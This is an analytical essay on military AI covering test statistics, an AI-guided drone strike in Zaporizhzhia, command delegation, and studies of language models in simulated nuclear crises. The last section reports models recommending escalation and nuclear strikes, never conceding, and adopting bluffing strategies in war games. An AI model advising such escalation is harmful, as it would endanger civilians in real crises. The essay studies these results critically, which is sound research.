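If a system fails in a share *p* of its uses, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system with a 1 percent failure rate therefore has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰). A perfect record in 300 trials is good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, but it does not show that the rate is zero. In general, *n* trials without a failure give an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence, found by setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05.

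| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | about 0.01 |

A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 16 in 1,000. Whether a limit of 10 or 16 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure and on how often people fail at the same task.

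Some industries demand far higher reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite a safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take 300,000 trials without a failure. They also cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours to show, or more than 340,000 years of flying. Regulators therefore also need evidence about how a system works, and they require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. A learned model provides much less such evidence.

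The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose an army flies 300 tests, 30 over each of ten sites, and whether the software fails depends entirely on the site. It has then really run ten trials, and the failure rate across sites could be as high as 26 percent. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30 percent, because it is less exact for small numbers.)

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the war. Software might never fail in clear air but fail 10 percent of the time in smoke. If only 6 of the 300 tests involve smoke, it has a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) of passing them all. If half the uses in the war then involve smoke, about 50 in 1,000 will fail. That is five times the limit calculated from the tests, which applies only to conditions with as little smoke as the tests had.

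Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that AI agents weaken the link between test results and behaviour in the field in many ways at once. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Such testing could meet every formal requirement and still be a poor guide to how the agents will behave in use.

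They think testers can still make narrower claims. Testers might certify that one version of an agent finds launchers in desert imagery less than two days old, rather than that the agent plans strikes safely. They might also give the certificate an expiry date. A commander could then at least recognise when he was using the software outside the conditions in which it was tested.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

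On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) describes what Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators concluded from the wreckage. They say people programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, and once it was close, software chose the exact object to attack, most likely propane tanks.

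If they are right, it was an autonomous weapon, although people had chosen the place. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Kramer that it would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. The account comes from the Ukrainian side and outside experts, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it (Outlook India, 2026).

The evidence varies in strength. The drones had no antennas and the group of about six gave off no radio signals, so nobody was steering them by radio, but they could have been flying to stored coordinates, which requires no antenna. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers, which can process camera images, but other drones already use AI to follow a target that a pilot has selected. The code is the strongest evidence. Ukrainian officials say it showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and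 attack, though Kramer reports only their description of it.

His colleagues photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, according to the Russian news site's summary, Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The evidence that Russia is testing such drones is therefore stronger than the public evidence about that particular drone.

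Kramer writes that the drone crashed into a wall as it tried to reach the gas station, and The Insider, another Russian news site, reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building. The deaths therefore also don't show that the software chose the wrong object. Even if the operators had known exactly which tank the drone would choose, they might not have known whom it would kill.

A more predictable drone would not have made the attack safe for civilians either. If this one had worked as its operators apparently intended, it would have exploded at propane tanks in a city gas station. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed its test drones at pumps and tanks as well as military recruitment centres. Someone made the most important decision about the risk to civilians before the launch, by choosing the gas station as the target.

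### Predictable to whom?

An army wants to know what its own weapons will do, but it doesn't want the enemy to know. The enemy can find out quickly if it recovers one. Some of the Zaporizhzhia drones landed intact, and the computer in the drone that killed the three civilians was reportedly not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its terrain images and its list of target types. A defender with that list could cover real tanks or put up fake ones.

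The Russians could respond by retraining the software, which would make its behavior harder for Ukraine to predict, but Russian operators would also find it harder to predict for a while. Encryption would be better, since it hides the system's behavior without changing it. But an enemy who watches enough attacks may still work out how the system behaves.

Randomness is less of a problem when it affects only things the commander doesn't need to know. A drone could choose at random among five routes, as long as all five avoid the hospital and end in the same field. The commander would still know where the drone will arrive, even though the enemy couldn't predict its route. If the software also chose the target at random, neither of them could predict what it would attack. Even random routes create a problem for friendly air-defence crews, who have to tell the drone from an enemy's and could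 shoot it down by mistake, as Patriot crews did with friendly aircraft in Iraq.

### Limits in place of understanding

Even if nobody can fully explain a system, a commander can restrict where it operates, for how long and against what. *Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that older automated weapons caused less concern partly because they stayed in one place, close to their users, and attacked only simple types of target. The users knew roughly where the weapons would use force and could switch them off if something changed.

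The effect of such limits is easy to underestimate. In an example with invented numbers, the drone that looks for rocket launchers searches an area where each square kilometre has one civilian truck at the start and gains another every hour. The drone inspects every truck and mistakes 2 percent of them for launchers.

| Search area | Duration | Trucks inspected | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
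| 4 km² | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.12 |
| 4 km² | 24 hours | 100 | 2 |
| 100 km² | 30 minutes | 150 | 3 |
| 100 km² | 24 hours | 2,500 | 50 |

A drone with one warhead would attack the first truck it mistook for a launcher. If there were no real launchers, the chance of such an attack within half an hour would be about 11 percent in the small area and 95 percent in the large one. The software and people's understanding of it would be the same in both cases.

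These figures still depend on the 2 percent, which comes from tests. If smoke raised it to 20 percent, the chance of hitting a truck in the small area would rise from 11 to 74 percent. Whatever the rate, if the limits hold, the worst case is one explosion somewhere in those four square kilometres during that half hour. A commander who could accept that outcome wherever the drone struck, for example on a stretch of sea with no civilian ships, has little need to understand the software. In a town, where he could not accept it, he again relies on the software to choose the right target.

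Limits on target type are weaker than they sound, because a recognition model identifies objects by their appearance, and a propane tank looks the same at an army depot and at a gas station. Limiting a weapon to targets that civilians rarely own, such as missile launchers, helps more, provided the software can recognise them.

The limits can also fail. A drone that finds its position by comparing the ground with stored images may leave its permitted area without detecting it. Battery life is a more dependable limit, since it works even when the navigation software has the wrong position. The Patriot system had much of what PAX describes, with a known position, a crew beside it and a main task of stopping missiles, but its radar covered airspace full of allied aircraft.

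Limits on a weapon cannot correct a bad choice of target. The missiles that struck the school at Minab had a fixed destination and were, by most measures, far more predictable than the Zaporizhzhia drone, but they hit the school because the Americans were wrong about the building.

Some groups doubt that limits are enough. Article 36, a British weapons-policy organisation, argues that users must understand a system sufficiently or they lose the ability to predict what it will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Taddeo and colleagues propose keeping the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and accepting less risk for more serious decisions. That principle suggests combining limits with understanding, and requiring more of one where the other is weak.

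Tight limits also have a military drawback. An army can send the drone to the right four square kilometres in the right half hour only if it already knows roughly where the launcher is. The less it knows, the larger the area it has to search, and the more it depends on software whose mistakes it cannot foresee.

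## Does AI move decisions up to headquarters or down to the front?

Somebody has to pick those four square kilometres and that half hour. It could be a captain near the launcher or a general watching a screen in another country. The same software could help either, so its abilities alone don't determine who decides.

US Army doctrine favours leaving decisions to commanders at the front, because mission command lets subordinates choose how to carry out a superior's intent. Under central control, the superior also decides how, or insists on approving the important steps. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) lists what the Army believes mission command requires, including competence, mutual trust and a willingness to accept risk.

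Prussian officers developed mission command in the nineteenth century, when armies had spread out too far for one man to direct a battle. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, give much of the credit to Helmuth von Moltke, who issued general directives in place of detailed orders. If Moltke delegated mainly because he couldn't see the whole battle, a general who can see everything may have no reason to delegate. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a prediction from 1996 that mission command would die with "the last non-digital company command". Western armies still teach mission command thirty years later, though they don't always practise it.

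Simonetti and Tripodi compare a German armoured division crossing France in 1940 with the US 1st Marine Division advancing through Iraq in 2003. The German division made its own decisions, and its superiors had no technology for controlling it in detail. The whole chain of command watched the Marines from afar, and their commander kept his autonomy only because his superiors let him. In Afghanistan, superiors often withheld that autonomy, and the commander of the entire theatre had to approve targets for squad or platoon operations. Central control of small strikes is therefore older than the current AI tools.

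### Why superiors hold on to decisions

A bad strike can drive away a government's allies or widen a war, and generals and ministers take the blame. They therefore keep the riskiest decisions for themselves, and they control the use of nuclear weapons most strictly. Some also keep decisions because they doubt that their junior officers are good enough to make them.

The law gives them another reason. A commander can be criminally responsible for subordinates' war crimes if he knew or should have known about them and did nothing. A live feed of the battlefield adds to what he should have known, so he may step in more often. (A cynical commander may prefer not to watch.)

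Simonetti and Tripodi warn that when everyone from the squad to the theatre headquarters sees the same picture, a commander can be tempted to stop guiding the team like a coach and start moving its members like chess pieces. Remotely operated weapons also encourage centralized control, because a leader who doesn't send ground troops has less need for a headquarters near the fighting, and so has fewer people to delegate to.

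John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who studied German command, described mission command as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to give him wide freedom in how he does it. Economists would call this a delegation problem. The captain knows things about the town that the general doesn't, but he may also have different priorities, such as protecting his own soldiers at greater risk to civilians. The general has to weigh the captain's knowledge against the chance that their priorities differ.

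Suppose, for illustration, that 100 fleeting targets appear. The captain would misjudge *s* of them, and would judge another *d* correctly but handle them in a way the general wouldn't want. Headquarters would misjudge *h*, and *l* would escape while it decided. If the general considers a departure from his wishes *w* times as bad as any other failure, he should delegate to the captain when *s* + *wd* is smaller than *h* + *l*.

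| Who decides | Misjudged | Against the general's wishes | Escaped | Total if *w* = 1 | Total if *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain, no software | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 | 50 |
| Headquarters, no software | 25 | 0 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| Captain with software | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 44 |
| Captain with software that records his decisions | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 19 |
| Headquarters with software | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
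| The same, with links down a fifth of the time | 6 | 0 | 22 | 28 | 28 |

Without software, a general who counts all failures equally should delegate the decision. A general should keep it only if *w* is more than about 3.1, which is (35 − 10) / 8. That may be why the same general lets a captain choose the road to a village but decides himself whether to bomb it.

Software can favor giving the decision to either headquarters or the captain. With a better view and faster approval, headquarters does slightly better than a captain with similar tools. If the captain's software also records his decisions for later review, and he departs from orders less often as a result, he again does better than headquarters. A general who sets *w* at 5 keeps the decision, with or without software, unless the enemy jams his links. If that happens, he should delegate only if the software records what the captain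 does.

The table counts failures by the general's standards, which may be bad. If a captain spares a building because he has seen children there, but the general wanted it destroyed, that counts as a failure.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay separate two parts of a decision in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether the shapes under a net are launchers. Judgement determines what the outcomes are worth, such as how many civilian deaths would be too many. They argue that as machine learning makes prediction easier, good data and clear human judgement become more valuable, because prediction needs both to be useful. In the table, software cuts the captain's misjudgements from 10 to 4 but leaves the 8 cases in which he and the general want different things. Their share of his failures rises from 44 to 67 percent,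 so it matters more whose judgement prevails.

They predict that people will stay important, but not which people. A general who can state his judgement clearly in advance ("nothing within 500 metres of a clinic") can have engineers write it into the software, and so decide for every captain at once. When he can't, because the answer depends on who is sleeping in the outbuildings that week, somebody nearby has to judge. Their argument also rests on economic theory and doesn't measure which ranks gain authority when an army adopts AI.

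### More data at the top

The most powerful AI models need large data centres, where a few engineers can serve thousands of users. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* describes how this favours a hub-and-spoke structure. Some operations need central coordination anyway. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told the outlet that missiles and cyberattacks can start thousands of miles apart and converge on one target, but only if someone at a higher level coordinates them.

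AI also makes monitoring easier. A general used to be able to watch only a few units closely, because watching takes staff. Software could compare every unit's movements with the plan and alert him when one departs from it. He might then delegate more, knowing that he would catch a bad decision early, or he might interfere more. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* reports the French Army's observation that "centralising digital tools", along with bureaucracy, can slow, paralyse or discourage subordinates' initiative. The observation draws on the army's own experience, but it isn't a measurement and isn't specific to AI.

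AI could make remote approval faster, which would weaken the doctrinal case for delegating decisions on fleeting targets. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites a public report that Maven cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to under a minute.

Simonetti and Tripodi expect AI to speed up observing, interpreting and acting, while the decision stays human and moves further up the chain of command. They reason that if two sides' machines react to each other within seconds, leaders may see central control as the best way to keep up. They think the general's staff could also lose influence, because a leader who treats the software as an oracle may stop asking experienced advisers. Fewer people would then take part in decisions, even at headquarters.

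Jensen and Kwon believe that AI supports mission command, but one of their ideas could undermine it. They imagine a soldier telling a swarm of drones what he wants to achieve and leaving the swarm to work out how. A general could do this as easily as a captain, and would then need fewer captains. He would still have a delegation problem, because software that has learned a slightly wrong objective also departs from his wishes, possibly in every unit at once.

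### Jammed links and small headquarters

Central control works only while headquarters survives and can talk to its units. One US Army general called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", and Kott told Breaking Defense that a cluster of tents, vehicles and antennas survives there for minutes. A headquarters deep underground is safer, but it still needs hundreds or thousands of links to aircraft, ships and troops. An enemy can jam or hack those links, or alter some of the messages so that people stop trusting the rest. Chinese doctrine calls this approach "system destruction warfare".

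Image analysis has also become portable. Dave Sterling, whose company Royce Geo makes image-analysis software, told Breaking Defense that a satellite antenna used to weigh 160 pounds and take three men to carry. Now, he said, one person can run object recognition with a laptop, a battery and a backpack terminal for Starlink, a satellite internet service. He was describing his own product, which runs a slimmed-down model on the laptop. A captain who uses it gives up some accuracy but doesn't need a distant server to analyse each image.

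AI could also shrink headquarters. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, suggested that forward command posts could plan complex operations without a large staff, which would make them harder to find and hit. But an army could split one big command post into ten small ones and still require a general's approval for every strike. The XVIII Airborne Corps' small team on Maven is consistent with authority moving either way, because a small unit might now be able to run its own targeting, or a corps might be able to run it for every small unit.

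Matei and Reed offer the most detailed plan for using AI to help the front. They start from research on information overload, which finds that extra information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They conclude that front-line units should send up a lot of data and get a little back. In their example, software sends a battalion commander one message instead of 40 reports about collapsed bridges. The message warns him about the main supply route and recommends another route. He can decide faster because he has less to read.

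The battalion commander also has less information on which to base a disagreement. He can't tell from the message whether half the reports came from one unreliable observer, or which other routes the software considered. Under this plan, tactical teams see only what helps them act within their superior's intent, while higher headquarters can see everything. Matei and Reed acknowledge that this visibility may tempt senior commanders to micromanage every tactical decision, and they rely on careful design to prevent it. But whoever decides what the battalion commander needs to know, probably someone outside his battalion, has considerable influence over what he does.

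Deference to AI would increase that influence. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that, as confidence in AI grows, junior leaders under time pressure will tend to follow its recommendations with little scrutiny. A captain could then approve every strike himself, as mission command requires, while most of the real influence over those decisions moved up to headquarters.

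Some writers want authority to move back and forth between headquarters and the front. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that the human role should shift with the tempo of the fighting and the risk of escalation. In another version, headquarters takes control to coordinate a complex operation and then hands it back. Supporters of these proposals don't show that armies can carry them out. Handing control back may be the hard part, because a captain who has spent months waiting for approval may, like Bainbridge's plant operators, be out of practice when communications fail.

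### What exercises have measured

Both sides rely mostly on argument and history, and the few figures concern speed. Matei and Reed cite a simulation by systems-engineering students at West Point in which AI decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. Either a captain or a general could use the time saved, so the result doesn't show whether AI moves decisions up or down the chain of command.

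Matei and Reed also cite an Army article about Project Convergence, a large exercise in early 2025. The Army used the exercise to test Next Generation Command and Control, which combines data from many separate systems. The article reports faster communication and better decisions. However, the Army is describing its own product, and the article is more about how well the system worked than about who used it to make decisions.

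A more useful exercise would give the same units similar targets with and without a shared picture, and cut communications links at random. Observers would record who made each decision, how often a superior overruled a subordinate, and which of them was right about the target. The results could replace the invented numbers in the table.

### Ukraine

According to Matei and Reed, Ukraine's Delta system began as a digital map and now serves the country's whole military through the cloud. Its Avengers application detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once, and its Vezha application helps analysts classify what drones have filmed. At a NATO exercise in July 2024, Delta worked with 15 command systems from 10 countries.

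That result is good evidence that Delta can exchange data with allies' systems, but it doesn't show whether Delta moved decisions up or down, since generals and captains can both see a shared map. Matei and Reed illustrate the benefit to the front with a scene near Bakhmut, which they say in a note is fictional. A captain sees a single alert about an armoured column and gets a strike within moments. Even there, the captain *requests* the strike, so presumably somebody else approves it.

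Ukrainian and foreign observers have credited mission command for Ukraine's early tactical success against a Russian army that relied on detailed orders from above. This evidence comes from a real war, but it mostly covers the first months, and it can't separate the effect of command style from the effects of foreign weapons, foreign intelligence and defending one's own country. It is even weaker evidence about the effects of AI.

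Cheap drones let small units do more damage. Drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to the Reuters report *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* in The Straits Times. Kott sees the damage that two soldiers with a drone can do as a reason to move decisions towards the front. It also gives superiors a reason to watch those two soldiers more closely, because their mistakes have become more destructive too.

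### The United States and its new command

American officers disagree more about what mission command means than about whether they support it. Jensen and Kwon describe its orders as "centralized planning, decentralized execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects to that kind of wording because even the Russian army leaves execution to subordinates. Under its stricter definition, a superior centralises only the intent. A US headquarters that used AI to plan every movement could claim to practise mission command under the looser definition but not the stricter one.

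Jensen and Kwon trace the American revival of the idea after 2012 to Iraq and Afghanistan, where central control had not kept up with events. But they also describe an Army shifting its focus from the brigade to the division, which is larger and has a more senior commander. The use of Maven in the hurried planning before the Minab strike also took place at headquarters.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. An interim effort called Project Agincourt is supposed to prepare for it by "distributing decisions and dollars closer to frontline units", as Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes him. He was describing decisions about which machines to develop and buy, and how quickly, so the announcement is not evidence about who will approve strikes.

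Even control over buying is moving in both directions. Under Hegseth's memorandum, a small Pentagon office will recommend how to shift investment across the armed forces, although the services will probably keep most of the money, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army's guidance, issued a day later, centralises authority to acquire autonomous systems in a single executive.

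The Autonomous Warfare Command may not be created. Hegseth wants a path to it by October 2027. In early December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Agincourt's leaders had set deadlines for the coming months, including finding a nominee to lead the command by early January. But Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes weak support in Congress, and *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass.

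If the command is created, it could influence strikes without approving any. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill proposes a similar command with the authority to run operational tests. The people who run those tests would help decide how well the software must recognise a launcher, and every captain who used it would rely on that standard.

Agent Network, the Pentagon's programme for AI agents, may matter more for who decides. It covers battle management as well as decision support, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. If a theatre commander's staff controls the agents and sends the agents' plans down to units, decisions will tend to move up to headquarters. Agents that a company commander can direct, and can still run without a communications link, would instead support decisions at the front.

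### China

One claim about China is that the Communist Party has reason to prefer machines, because it fears independent-minded officers and machines have no political ambitions. The opposite claim is that the party distrusts anything it can't supervise, including machines. A political commissar, the party's representative in a unit, can question an officer about his reasons but can't do the same with a learned model.

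The analysts who spoke to Breaking Defense in early 2024 support the premise of the first claim. Kevin Pollpeter of CNA, a US research organisation, said that the Chinese military is the armed wing of the Communist Party and that the commissars' role has, if anything, grown under Xi Jinping. Kaushal pointed to the "Five Incapables", the military's own criticism of its officers, which includes lower-ranking officers' difficulty operating under uncertainty.

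But the party may not want machines to replace them. Pollpeter said that much Chinese military writing on AI describes a sort of chief of staff. The commander gives it parameters, it generates options, and he decides. Such a machine would take over staff work and leave the commander in place, with a commissar beside him. Leaders who doubt their junior officers also have a reason not to give them AI, since an officer who struggles with uncertainty may struggle to notice when the software is wrong.

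Some Chinese writers want front-line commanders to have more power. Pollpeter said their work on "informatization", the use of information technology to network forces, strongly favours pushing authority down to the lowest levels, though he doubted that this would happen in practice. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND, another US research organisation, said that some writers imagine AI helping front-line commanders make decisions, but that outsiders can't easily tell whether such ideas influence the leadership. Both accounts are Western summaries of Chinese texts, and the officers who publish theories may have little say over policy.

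None of the analysts cites a Chinese text in which the party rejects machines it can't supervise, so that claim remains a plausible inference from the commissar system. Both claims could be partly right, because they may apply to different machines. Software that plans at headquarters or reports on officers strengthens the party's supervision, whereas the party can't supervise a drone that keeps choosing targets after its link fails. If the party cares most about control, China will probably adopt software for headquarters faster than it lets junior officers use AI on their own when they are cut off. Reports of Chinese exercises could test this prediction if they described what company commanders may do once they lose contact with their superiors.

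China's political system isn't enough to predict whether its army will use AI to move decisions up to headquarters or down to the front. Dean Cheng, a China specialist at the US Institute of Peace, warned against assuming that authoritarian armies can't innovate, and gave Nazi Germany's rockets and Blitzkrieg as counterexamples. Mission command is another, since it originated in the Prussian king's army and Hitler's armoured divisions practised it in France.

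## Do machines choose differently from people in a crisis?

Much Chinese military writing on AI describes a machine drafting options and a commander choosing one. The Pentagon's planned AI agents would also offer commanders options. If the machine's options differ from those a human staff would have drafted, a war may unfold differently even if a leader makes every final choice. Researchers have studied this mainly by placing language models in invented crises, either to play a state or to advise its leader.

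A study has to give people and machines the same crisis to show whether they choose differently, and only one of the six main studies did. The other five compare models with each other or with the historical record, in which nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

### Experts and models in the Taiwan Strait

The exception is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). In its war game, 214 national-security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a standoff with China near Taiwan. Each team first set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews, and the team had to recommend what to do next. The researchers also had three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) simulate whole teams in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up.

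Teams could choose among 21 actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of them, choosing each about as often as they did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. Some of the differences favoured restraint, as all three models were more likely than the experts to tell crews to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let the new weapon do the targeting.

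Experts and models differed more clearly in how often they switched from restraint to aggression between the two moves. Experts who had chosen restraint in the first move turned aggressive in the second 65 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4, 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. The experts' figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so GPT-4 may not have differed from them.

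The simulated advisers also hardly ever argued with each other. The models' choices did not change significantly whether the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. A staff that used such a model to predict a government's response would have got much the same answer for a hawkish government as for a dovish one.

Lamparth and his co-authors say only that models can be much more aggressive than people, though later writers sometimes cite this study as showing that they are. Simulating a longer discussion made GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's choices more aggressive and closer to the experts', which implies that without any discussion these models were less aggressive than the experts.

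The other well-known early study had no human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and the game began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. The researchers tested five models from 2023 and found escalation in all of them. It often came suddenly, and the nations tended to build up arms against each other. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, and nuclear strikes were rare.

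In each of these games the same model ran all eight nations, so an aggressive model always faced seven copies of itself. This makes it hard to say what it would have done against people. The worry also predates language models. Rivera and his colleagues cite historical research by Emery, who found that wargames with heavy computer automation led to nuclear use more often than games between people.

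### Twenty-one games between models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a much more elaborate contest in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then acted. Their actions did not have to match their announcements.

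The players chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a hidden number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A limited nuclear strike on a military target had a value of 450, and a threat to destroy major cities had a value of 850.

| Model (14 games each) | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
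| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2, both by accident |

The accidents were part of the design. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising it by one to three steps without telling the opponent why. GPT-5.2 twice chose an action just short of all-out war, and the program raised it to all-out war.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95 percent) and concludes that the taboo on nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models. His count is a bit too broad because it includes every choice at 450 or above, and the actions at 850 and 950 are threats and final preparations. According to his appendix, a side made such a threat three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. In some of the 20 games, a side may also have crossed the 450 threshold by accident.

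The scoring rule matters more. After each turn, the side that had acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a side that wanted its biggest threats to count had a reason to use a small nuclear weapon first. Nuclear combat wore down both armies, but civilian deaths carried no penalty.

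No model picked any of the eight concessions in 658 choices. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". It is less puzzling under these rules, because a side that conceded while its opponent attacked would lose ground faster. The models did not see the numbers behind the rules, but they could learn which moves worked from the territory balance and the record of past moves.

Payne also found that GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. Counting games against itself, it reached 450 in one of six games without a deadline and in every game with one. But the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening briefings. In one, the player read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the leaders. Payne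 acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the story. Giving the same briefing with and without a time limit could separate them.

Some of the quotations that make the models sound like scheming statesmen also come partly from the briefing. Gemini wrote of using its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool, which Payne presents as a deliberate madman strategy, but the phrase comes from the profile he gave State Beta's leader. He replies to this kind of objection that every model played each side and kept its own habits. That is good evidence that the models differ from each other, but not that Gemini invented the strategy.

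### Questions without an opponent

Benchmarks are simpler tests, in which a model gives one recommendation per question. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They varied the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions, and put these to seven models. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

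*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a follow-up by the same lead researchers, tested eight newer models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. No model was the most hawkish on every measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation most often (58 percent of answers), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 percent).

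The models' advice varied a lot by country. On average, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31 percent of the answers when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. But in the 2025 benchmark, the United States was among the countries that got the more escalatory advice. The two benchmarks used different models and different questions, so it is hard to say which change reversed the pattern. Jensen and his co-authors warn against calling such differences bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

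Nuclear use appeared in under 2 percent of the benchmark's answers but in 95 percent of Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark figure counts single answers, while a game in his tournament had about 31 choices on average, counting both sides. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 percent of games would contain at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). To reach 95 percent of games, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 percent. The contest itself could account for the remaining difference between 2 and 9 percent per choice, because a benchmark question has no opponent to beat and no territory to lose.

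### The same model in three tasks

A third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), asked nine models, again including GPT-5.2, to advise a nuclear-armed country called Alpha in the last round of a board game. Alpha's rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A launch won the game at once and at no risk. Alpha was losing in one version, level in another, and about to win anyway in the third. Touchent ran each version 30 times in each of four languages, without mentioning civilians or ethics.

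| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Advise a side that can launch without risk | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power against another model | Reached 450 in 1 of 6 games without a deadline and 8 of 8 with one |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions in a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

One model went from launching almost every time to almost never. The rate at which GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear weapons depends on the task, so no single figure from these studies can serve as its general rate.

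### Where the choices come from

Touchent's main result is the best evidence on how training texts affect a model's choices. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about to win anyway, it launched nuclear weapons in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims, and that a model reasoning in Japanese draws on that writing.

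A second experiment separated the language of the prompt from the language in which the model was told to reason.

| Sonnet, about to win anyway | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

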